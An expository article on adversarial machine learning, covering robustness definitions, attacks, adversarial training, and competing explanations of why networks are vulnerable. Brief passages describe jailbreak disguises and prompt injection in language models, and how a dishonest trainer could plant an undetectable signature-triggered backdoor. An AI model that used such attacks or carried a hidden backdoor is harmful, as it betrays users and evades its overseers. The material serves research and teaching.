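# Whether machine learning systems can be made reliable, and what adversarial testing can show

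## What reliability, robustness and adversarial examples are

Machine learning systems are programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The developer starts with a general mathematical form that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples. The result is a model. Models sort photographs, filter mail, assess loan applications and write text. They usually do well on inputs that resemble their training data, but they usually also fail when somebody sets out to find an input that breaks them. Adversarial machine learning is the study of that weakness and of defences against it.

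The classic adversarial example involves an image classifier. A network labels a photograph "panda". Someone then uses knowledge of the network to compute a faint pattern and adds it to the picture. The network now names a different animal, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the panda to introduce the problem, more than a decade after the first reports.

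Language models, which write text in reply to a prompt, fail in a comparable way. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and put filters around them. These measures are called safeguards. A model that refuses a plain request sometimes answers the same request when it is placed inside a piece of role-play or a very long prompt, or followed by a string of gibberish. A prompt that works like this is called a jailbreak, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list all of these disguises among the ones researchers have used. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants hostile text in a web page or an email that the model will read on someone else's behalf.

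The history of adversarial examples starts with spam filters, which spammers evaded by misspelling suspicious words and padding their messages with innocent ones. From about 2004, researchers analysed such evasion mathematically, mostly for simple classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) gave a general method that also covered neural networks. The method repeatedly changes a malicious item in the direction that most lowers the model's score for maliciousness, until the model classifies the item as harmless. The paper's realistic test case was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Adding five to ten keywords to a file was almost always enough to get it past a linear classifier, which adds up weighted counts. In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy,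 Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the same weakness in the deep networks that had just transformed image recognition. The researchers made almost invisible changes to photographs that a well-known network had labelled correctly, and the network then labelled every one of the randomly chosen pictures shown in the paper "ostrich". They named such inputs "adversarial examples" and found that many of them also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data.

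From here on, an adversarial example is an input that somebody chose to make a model give a wrong answer, although the right answer is clear or has not changed. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the literature often leaves the precise meaning implicit, and three versions are in common use. In what follows, $f$ is the model, $c$ is the correct labelling, $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the altered one.

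- The model's answer moves: $f(x') \neq f(x)$.
- The model's answer on the altered input differs from the correct label of the original: $f(x') \neq c(x)$.
- The model is wrong about the altered input itself: $f(x') \neq c(x')$.

People care about the third definition, but usually nobody can measure it because nobody has labelled $x'$. The definitions can give different results. In one experiment, Biggio's group altered a handwritten 3 until it looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. A classifier that answers "7" fails under the first two definitions, but whether it fails under the third depends on what one thinks the altered picture shows. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) gives a condition under which the first and third definitions agree: the model was right about the original, and the alteration is too small to change the true label. Most work on images tries to meet this condition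 by keeping alterations small.

### Average use and the worst case

Reliability is a low rate of failure over the inputs a system will receive in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) expresses it as the probability of misclassification per input. That probability depends on the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in the application. The method divides the input space into small cells, estimates how well the model performs in each, and weights the cells by how often real inputs fall in them, so errors in rarely used cells have little effect on the estimate.

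A system is robust if it behaves correctly on every input that a stated threat model allows, including the worst one. A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows, wants and may change, and of the resources they have. Robustness has no definite meaning without one. For the PDF detector, Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add keywords, up to a limit, but not remove any, since removing an object tends to corrupt the file. A detector that is robust against that attacker may still fail against one who can rewrite the file from scratch.

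A system can be reliable without being robust. A hypothetical depot uses a machine to read the postcodes on 10,000 parcels a day. The machine misreads 10 of them, a failure rate of 0.1%. But someone with a fine pen and knowledge of the model can make it misread any parcel by adding a mark too faint for a clerk to notice. The machine is highly reliable as long as nobody does this, but it is not at all robust. If someone starts marking 200 parcels a day, misreadings rise to about 210, or 2.1%, even though the machine hasn't changed.

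Reader B gets 98% of printed labels right, and keeps getting those right whatever faint marks anyone adds. That is a strong result under a threat model of faint marks on printed labels. But if 40% of the depot's parcels carry handwritten labels and B misreads half of those, then out of 10,000 parcels it fails on 120 printed labels and 2,000 handwritten ones, a failure rate of 21.2%. B fails this often without any attack, because the threat model didn't include handwritten labels. Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may rest on a threat model that doesn't cover ordinary changes in the data.

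Robustness makes a system's error rate independent of how hard attackers try. B's error rate on printed labels stays at 2% however many people mark parcels, while A's stays low only as long as the people who send parcels have no reason to cause errors.

At least one real network has behaved much like Reader A. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and it made errors on 1.64% of test images. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, alterations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root-mean-square) were enough to reduce its accuracy on its own training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on that network, so a tester who only added noise and counted mistakes would have found nothing, even though smaller alterations could make the network misread every training image.

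### Robust risk

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the worst-case idea the form that most later work uses. It takes two steps. First comes the worst loss that an attacker can cause at a single input:

$$w_\theta(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The average of that worst loss over inputs is the robust risk of the model:

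$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,w_\theta(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $(x,y)$ is an input with its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which such pairs come. The alteration is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of alterations that the threat model allows. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over inputs, in this case the average loss when the attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each input.

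The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker sees each input before choosing a change for it. An attacker who had to choose one change in advance and use it on every input would be weaker. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only "no change", the formula becomes the ordinary risk that standard training tries to lower. Robust risk takes the worst case around each input but still averages across inputs, so it depends on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contained only printed labels, reader B's trouble with handwriting would not show up in its robust risk.

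For images, $\mathcal{S}$ is most often a limit on how much any pixel's value may change, such as 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. This limit is an imperfect stand-in for what a person would regard as "the same picture", but computers can work with it. Its size matters. Mądry's group point to an earlier result of 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1, and observe that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. No classifier can tell what such an image originally showed, so the 70% must reflect a weak attack.

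In practice, researchers mostly use two simpler figures. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model handles correctly when they are unchanged. Robust accuracy is the share it still handles correctly after the worst allowed change. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave an input unchanged. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk. Robust accuracy can be far lower than clean accuracy. A digit-reading network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, and a simple one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance" because models that beat people on ordinary inputs can drop to the level of random guessing under attack. The same paper mentions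 that some adversarial images also fool people who have little time to look.

A measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, because the definition concerns the worst allowed change and an experimenter can test only the worst change that a search finds. A better search can therefore lower the figure. One network that Mądry's group trained to resist attack scored 95.6% against the one-step attack and 89.3% against the group's most thorough attack. In earlier tests by Biggio's group, neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than linear classifiers, because the score was nearly flat around most malicious files and the downhill search stopped almost at once. When the group added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, it found ways to evade the networks. Deliberate searching of this kind is called adversarial testing, or red teaming when the target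 is a whole AI system. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs with knowledge of the defence.

### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting the attacker has the model itself, parameters included. That allows the calculation of gradients, which show for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The one-step attack just mentioned moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the harmful direction:

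$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted amount and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient. Stronger versions take many small steps, recompute the gradient each time, and pull the result back whenever it leaves the allowed set.

In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes attackers who see the model's numerical scores, attackers who see only its final decision, and attackers who build a substitute model. An attacker of the third kind trains the substitute, or surrogate, on similar data, uses its gradients to find inputs that fool it, and tries those inputs on the real target. The surrogate can need surprisingly little data. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker 100 sample files, a fifth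 of the original training set, and the target's verdicts on them. Without their extra search term, evasion succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge of the target.

An attacker's access to a model affects how hard it is to find an input that makes the model fail, but not whether such an input exists, so the formula for robust risk has no term for what the attacker knows. Hiding a model's parameters may make attacks slower and more expensive, which can be worth doing, but it does not change the robust risk.

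### Training against attacks

The formula suggests its own remedy. If $\rho(\theta)$ measures the damage an ideal attacker can do, then a developer should look for the parameters that make it small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,w_\theta(x,y)\,\big]$$

This is adversarial training. Since $w_\theta$ is a maximum over attacks, the developer is looking for a minimum over models of that maximum. In practice, the developer takes a batch of training examples, runs an attack on each against the current model, adjusts the parameters to do better on the altered versions, and repeats with the next batch. The developer has to generate new attacks each time because every adjustment changes which alterations do the most harm.

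A theorem by Danskin explains why adjusting the network to the attacked inputs lowers the maximum loss, provided the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not smooth everywhere and that real attacks find only approximate maxima. Their evidence that the procedure still works is experimental. If the true robust risk were close to zero, almost no input would have an allowed change that caused a large loss, and this would hold even for attacks nobody has invented yet. A low loss against one particular attack is weaker evidence of robustness.

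### Why language models are harder to pin down

Each part of the formula is harder to apply when the model writes text, starting with $\mathcal{S}$, the set of allowed alterations. With images, the alteration has to be small because the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and getting "dog" is not an attack. With jailbreaks, Rando and colleagues point out, the output is forbidden whatever the prompt was. A hostile prompt therefore doesn't need to resemble any particular innocent one. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between prompts. Adding one "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing.

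If the attacker may replace any prompt with any other, the starting prompt no longer matters, and averaging over starting prompts has no effect on robust risk. If a forbidden output counts as 1 and any other output as 0, a model that always answers a given prompt in the same way has a robust risk of 1 if any possible prompt produces a forbidden output, and 0 otherwise. With only two possible values, robust risk is of little use for comparing systems. Researchers mostly report attack success rates instead, which measure the share of attempts or of forbidden requests on which a given attack works. These rates are useful, but they depend on the attack as much as on the model.

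The loss $L$ is also hard to define for language models. An image classifier's output can be checked against one right label, but a question has many acceptable replies, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers commonly use a second language model to judge the replies. Rando and colleagues point out that some judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless, and that judges can themselves be attacked. What counts as an attack is unsettled too. For example, a user who types out a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it gets a harmful output but learns nothing. Language models have no single counterpart to clean accuracy. A model that refuses every request resists all jailbreaks but is useless, so a robustness figure means little without some measure of how helpful the model remains, and people disagree about how to measure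 that.

Some of this is easier when the requirement is narrow. A program can check a rule like "Never send money to an account outside this list", so the loss is clear again, even though the set of possible prompts is still unlimited. But much of what developers want from safeguards can't be checked this way.

### Three meanings of "in principle"

Whether machine learning can be made reliable "in principle" is really three questions.

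1. **Existence.** Is there any model at all, among those that a computer could run, that is both accurate and robust for the task?
2. **Learnability.** Can a training procedure arrive at such a model with a feasible amount of data and computing?
3. **Knowability.** Given one particular model, can anyone establish that it is robust?

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. In the first case, existence fails. In the second and third, learnability fails, and in the fourth, both could still hold. The list omits knowability, which can fail even when existence and learnability hold.

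*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. Even if the answer to the first two questions is yes, so that a perfectly robust model exists and the company knows how to train it, a dishonest company can add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. In the paper's most general construction, the trigger is a digital signature, a pattern that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company can hide the signature in the last digits of an application. With the key, it can get whatever decision it likes by slightly changing any application, so every input has an adversarial example. Without the key, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the original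 and backdoored models has no feasible way to find even one input on which they differ. The backdoored model will therefore pass the bank's accuracy test and any search for adversarial examples that the bank can feasibly run.

The result applies to a trainer who sets out to deceive, not to a bank that trains its own model honestly. When the buyer can inspect every parameter, the proofs cover only certain simple kinds of model. A certificate is a proof that no input within a stated set changes a model's answer. It would settle the matter for those inputs, but the backdoored model cannot have a valid one, and a buyer who fails to obtain one does not know whether the model is bad or the proof is merely hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss a way around the problem without testing the finished model. The bank could supply the random numbers that training uses and demand a cryptographic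 proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This requires considerably more work from the company than honest training, and it helps only when the bank already knows which procedure to ask for.

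## Whether the vulnerability comes from the model or from the data

A dishonest company can plant a weakness in a model, but honestly trained networks have adversarial examples too, and researchers disagree about why. If the cause is a flaw in the networks or the training procedure, a better procedure might remove it. If the cause is in the data, every procedure that fits that data well may have the same problem, and developers would need a way to tell a model which patterns to ignore.

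### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Earlier explanations had instead blamed the networks' complexity, suggesting that the output might change so sharply between training examples that inputs the network gets wrong lie very close to inputs it gets right.

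A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Consider a colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high. Each pixel has three colour values, so the model has 3,072 inputs. Suppose that every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that an attacker may change each input by 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, so all the changes push the score the same way:

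$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If the signs are random instead, most of the pushes cancel out, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

The attacker's change moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise of the same size per input. The factor grows with the size of the picture and is 388 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. This is consistent with the results of Szegedy and colleagues, whose digit-reading network tolerated random noise but failed under smaller, deliberately chosen alterations. Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the model's answer depends on how far its scores usually lie from the boundary between two classes.

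Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack which treats a deep network as if it were linear should therefore work, and the one-step attack does this. They tried it on images of handwritten digits, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the attacked digits wrong. A deep network that read all ten digits got 89.4% wrong.

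The linear account also explains transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others. If networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, the same change will fool them all. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with two simpler classifiers, counting only the adversarially altered digits that both classifiers being compared got wrong. A linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern, did so 54.3% of the time. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer but doesn't explain all of it.

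On this account, making models less linear would reduce the vulnerability. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, so a user could have discarded them. However, simple RBF networks generalise poorly, and the more strongly non-linear networks that Goodfellow's group built to resist attack made many errors even on their own training examples. The group saw a tension between making models easy to train and making them resistant to attack, though better optimisation methods might eventually remove it.

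*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account more directly. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions within which the output is exactly linear. On a strict reading of the account, an image and its attacked copy should lie in the same region. The paper reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is much less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This refutes the strict reading, but a looser version survives, because a function can bend many times along a path and still rise steadily. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that adversarial examples span a connected space of about 25 dimensions, which fits the looser version better than it fits the older idea that they occupy isolated pockets.

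But the arithmetic above works for almost any set of weights, so it doesn't explain why training gives weight to patterns that no person would use.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks use these patterns because the patterns really do predict the right label. In their terms, a feature is any function $\phi$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a picture is. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

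$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,\phi(x)\,\big] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, y\,\phi(x+\delta)\,\big] > 0$$

A feature is non-robust if it helps on ordinary inputs but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour the shape of an ear over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

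To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. They picked a target class for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule under which, for example, every cat gets the target "dog".
3. They altered each photograph very slightly until the network classified it as the target.
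4. They gave the altered photograph the target's label, so a picture that anyone would call a cat now had the label "dog".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. The new networks got far more of the CIFAR-10 test photographs right than the 10% expected from guessing. The group repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

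| What the network trained on | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs (reduced set) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The training set labeled by the fixed rule gives the clearest evidence. Its pictures labeled "dog" have the visible shape of a cat and a faint pattern that the attack added. A network that learned the visible shapes would call every normal cat a dog and score close to zero on normal photographs. The new network got 43.7% of them right, so it must have learned from the faint patterns, and real members of the target class must have those patterns too.

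In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. They used a network made robust by adversarial training. To rebuild each picture, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the network's internal response matched its response to the original. The rebuilt picture should then contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a network with some robustness, although the training included no attacks. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability comes partly from the dataset, and that developers will have to build human preferences about features into training.

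### Replies to the feature account

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) checked whether the attack might also have added faint traces of visible features. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten features, all provably robust. When trained on the pictures with random targets, it classified 23.5% of normal photographs correctly, so visible features explain part of that result. When trained on the pictures with fixed-rule targets, it classified only 6.8% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Goh therefore found it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the fixed-rule result.

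Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the alterations mattered. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label the 50,000 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabeled. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs with their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the normal test photographs correctly. Wallace attributes this to distillation, meaning that the wrong labels pass information about the network that produced them to the new one.

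Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the comparison but not the criticism. They argued that features pass from one network to the next. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on that mistake would learn that green suggests a frog, which is often true. If the first network's features were useless on normal photographs, the second network would classify those photographs badly.

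Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by building adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern and are simply errors of one particular network. A standard attack changes a picture to raise the network's score for the target class. Nakkiran's version also keeps the right answer likely in ten other networks trained for the same task. It succeeded against the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but a freshly trained network gave the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelled-pictures experiment with a fixed rule for choosing the wrong labels. A network trained on the new examples reached 2.5% accuracy on normal photographs, compared with 23.7% when a standard attack supplied the examples.

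Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out such errors or to blame the data alone. They claimed that fixing errors will not be enough as long as networks also rely on useful features that an attacker can reverse. This claim is weaker than the original paper's title suggests, but the fixed-rule experiment supports it well.

The experiment with rebuilt pictures has held up less well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained on such pictures had only limited robustness against stronger attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for changes of up to 8/255, networks trained this way had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. For changes of up to 3/255, the figures were 42.2% and 83.2%.

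Li's group infer from the failure that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. Crawford's group, however, found that most successful attacks on these networks still manipulated non-robust features, and they argue that ordinary training had formed new ones from the rebuilt pictures. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon had earlier suggested, in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If they are right, nobody can filter out the non-robust features and leave the visible ones intact, which would make the Crawford group's result unsurprising.

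### When accuracy and robustness conflict

A model that ignores useful features may be less accurate because it uses less information. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed artificial data for which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

Each example belongs to a class $y$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. The many weak features are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature is right about 51% of the time, but the sign of their average is right about 99.9% of the time. The attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.06. This is far too little to reverse the strong feature, but for an example of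 class $+1$ it is enough to move the average of the weak features from $+0.03$ to $-0.03$, so that they look exactly like the weak features of the other class.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean accuracy of 95%, and a robust accuracy of 95% too. A classifier that uses only the weak ones has a clean accuracy of about 99.9% and almost no robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the advantages. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, and the strong feature is right with probability $p$, then

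$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ and a clean accuracy of 99%, the limit is $19 \times 0.01$, or 19%.

The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples, and only the weak features then indicate the right class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on at most 1% of all examples, so it must get at least four fifths of this 5% right by following the weak features against the strong one. Now the attacker takes an example whose strong feature is right and reverses its weak features. The result looks exactly like an example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, but they now point to the wrong class. It therefore gets at most one fifth of these examples right, and since they make up 95% of the data, that is at most 19% of all examples. In the other 5%, the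 attack makes both kinds of feature point to the wrong class. If the classifier's errors on clean data, 1% of all examples, all occur where the strong and weak features disagree, it gets all of these attacked examples wrong.

No training method or amount of data can beat this limit, but the proof needs data in which a permitted change can make a member of one class look exactly like a member of another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that standard image collections don't meet this condition, because images from different classes lay further apart than twice the size of the usual attacks. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most a distance $r$, and any two images from different classes are more than $2r$ apart. An attacked image is then at most $r$ from its original and more than $r$ from every image of another class, so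 a classifier that gives it the label of the nearest original image is always right. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these collections, and that existing training methods either let the output change too quickly around the examples or generalise too poorly.

This is a good reply to the claim that real photographs must behave like the toy data. It does not show how to build a robust model, because a rule that copies the label of the nearest known image does poorly on new photographs. The measured distances also cover only the images in the collections. Theorems about the geometry of high-dimensional spaces bear on the wider set of all photographs that anyone could take.

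### Solutions that training prefers

Training may miss a model that is both accurate and robust even when one exists. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe artificial data on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training on this data finds an accurate classifier that is not robust, and only adversarial training finds one that is both.

Nakkiran trained a standard network to tell black pictures from white ones, using 10,000 examples with slight random noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of them. With black at $-1$ and white at $+1$, a rule based on overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. The network was also robust after a single pass through the data. But once it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. The further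 training had made it memorise the wrong labels, which required its output to change very sharply between similar pictures. Engstrom's group note that the vulnerability disappears if there are no wrong labels or if training stops before the network overfits.

A network can be vulnerable even without wrong labels in its training data. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer networks trained by an idealised version of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, with infinitely small steps. Many different networks can fit the same training data perfectly, but the procedure tends towards some more than others, a tendency called its implicit bias. Here it favours networks that classify the training examples by a wide margin relative to the size of their parameters. Such a margin is a poor guide to how far an input must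 move before the network's answer changes. Vardi and colleagues proved that, when the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, every network of this kind is vulnerable to small changes in the input, even where a robust network fits the same examples.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to clustered data in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. They proved that the same bias produces networks that do well on new examples but are easy to attack. The attack adds a little of each cluster centre from one class and subtracts a little of each from the other. As in the linear account, these small changes together reverse the network's classification.

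This account is the most hopeful because it attributes the vulnerability to the training procedure, which developers can change. But its proofs cover only small networks and simple artificial data, and nobody has shown that the same bias explains most of the vulnerability of deep networks trained on photographs. Engstrom's group cited the rebuilt pictures as evidence against this account, since the same procedure produced more robust networks on different data. Crawford's group measured low robust accuracies, which weakens that objection.

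### Many features in few dimensions

A more recent account concerns how networks store features. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's internal values. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition.

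The overlaps cause interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others appear to be slightly present too. On normal inputs, few features are active at once, and the network can learn to ignore these small values. But an attacker can activate many overlapping features together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the target appears to rise by $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. The linear account uses the same arithmetic, but with pixels instead of internal features.

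Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and are trained to reconstruct them. Such networks represent more features when the features are rarer, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features occurred. They trained 30 networks and attacked each with input changes 10% as large as the average input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network had arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so the influence ran in both directions.

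Nobody can measure superposition directly in a realistic network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated it indirectly in ResNet18, an image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's internal values from a small number of features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for classifiers that had been through adversarial training, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the classifier's last stage from about 126 to 351, as one would expect if attackers exploit interference, but a one-step attack hardly changed it.

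The experiments on toy networks are convincing for networks of that kind. The ResNet18 evidence is weaker because it shows only that superposition falls when the network is made robust, not that reducing superposition makes it robust. Adversarial training may teach a classifier to ignore faint patterns, which would leave it fewer features to represent. Superposition would then fall as a side effect, even if it had never caused the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability. They argue that superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one, and that if it is the main cause, a robust network would have to give up part of that advantage.

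### Where the predictions differ

Transfer between networks has been the most useful test. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares a trained network to a hastily written program that passes its tests and has bugs everywhere else, but notes that this comparison fits badly with transfer, since separate quirks should not coincide. If the feature account is right, an attack should transfer to the extent that two networks have learned the same features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs and found that attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the mislabelled pictures.

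Crawford and colleagues used transfer to sort individual attacks. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points and measured how far each alteration moved the four networks' average output. They took a large movement as a sign of shared features, and almost no movement as a sign of an error peculiar to the attacked network. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and changes of up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks moved the other networks' average output less than a tenth as far as a real change of class would. For changes of up to 8/255, only 0.2% did. So both kinds are common, but at different sizes of attack. But the method can't distinguish a useful feature from a flaw that all such networks share, and both the linear and implicit-bias accounts predict such flaws.

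The same group tested the effect of removing the peculiar errors. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also perform well. It reduced the share of peculiar errors among successful attacks of up to 3/255 from about 40% to 16%, but robust accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%. The change per pixel needed to manipulate shared features stayed at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. This supports the claim by Engstrom's group that fixing errors is not enough.

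Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information about what a picture shows. If they do, they should also help methods that learn from pictures without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts. They trained networks in four ways, three of them without labels, and compared each result with the same method's accuracy on normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, pictures rebuilt from robust features gave at least 79% of the normal accuracy under every method, while pictures rebuilt from non-robust features gave as little as 31%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning. But they had extracted the features from networks trained with labels, so each method may have non-robust features of its own. They also found that attacks hardly transfer between methods, which is compatible with both explanations.

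The accuracy that networks lose when they are made robust has not so far shown which account is right. In the experiments of Crawford's group, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 87.8%. Such a loss could come from useful features that the network gave up, as in Tsipras's toy data, from the shortcomings of present methods, as Yang's group holds, or from lost capacity, as the superposition account holds. A method that achieved full accuracy and robustness together would refute the claim that the loss is inherent in photographs, but the failure to find one so far doesn't confirm that claim. A decisive test of the superposition account would reduce superposition in a realistic network without changing anything else and measure whether attacks become harder, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to do.

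## Whether a robust model can exist and be learned

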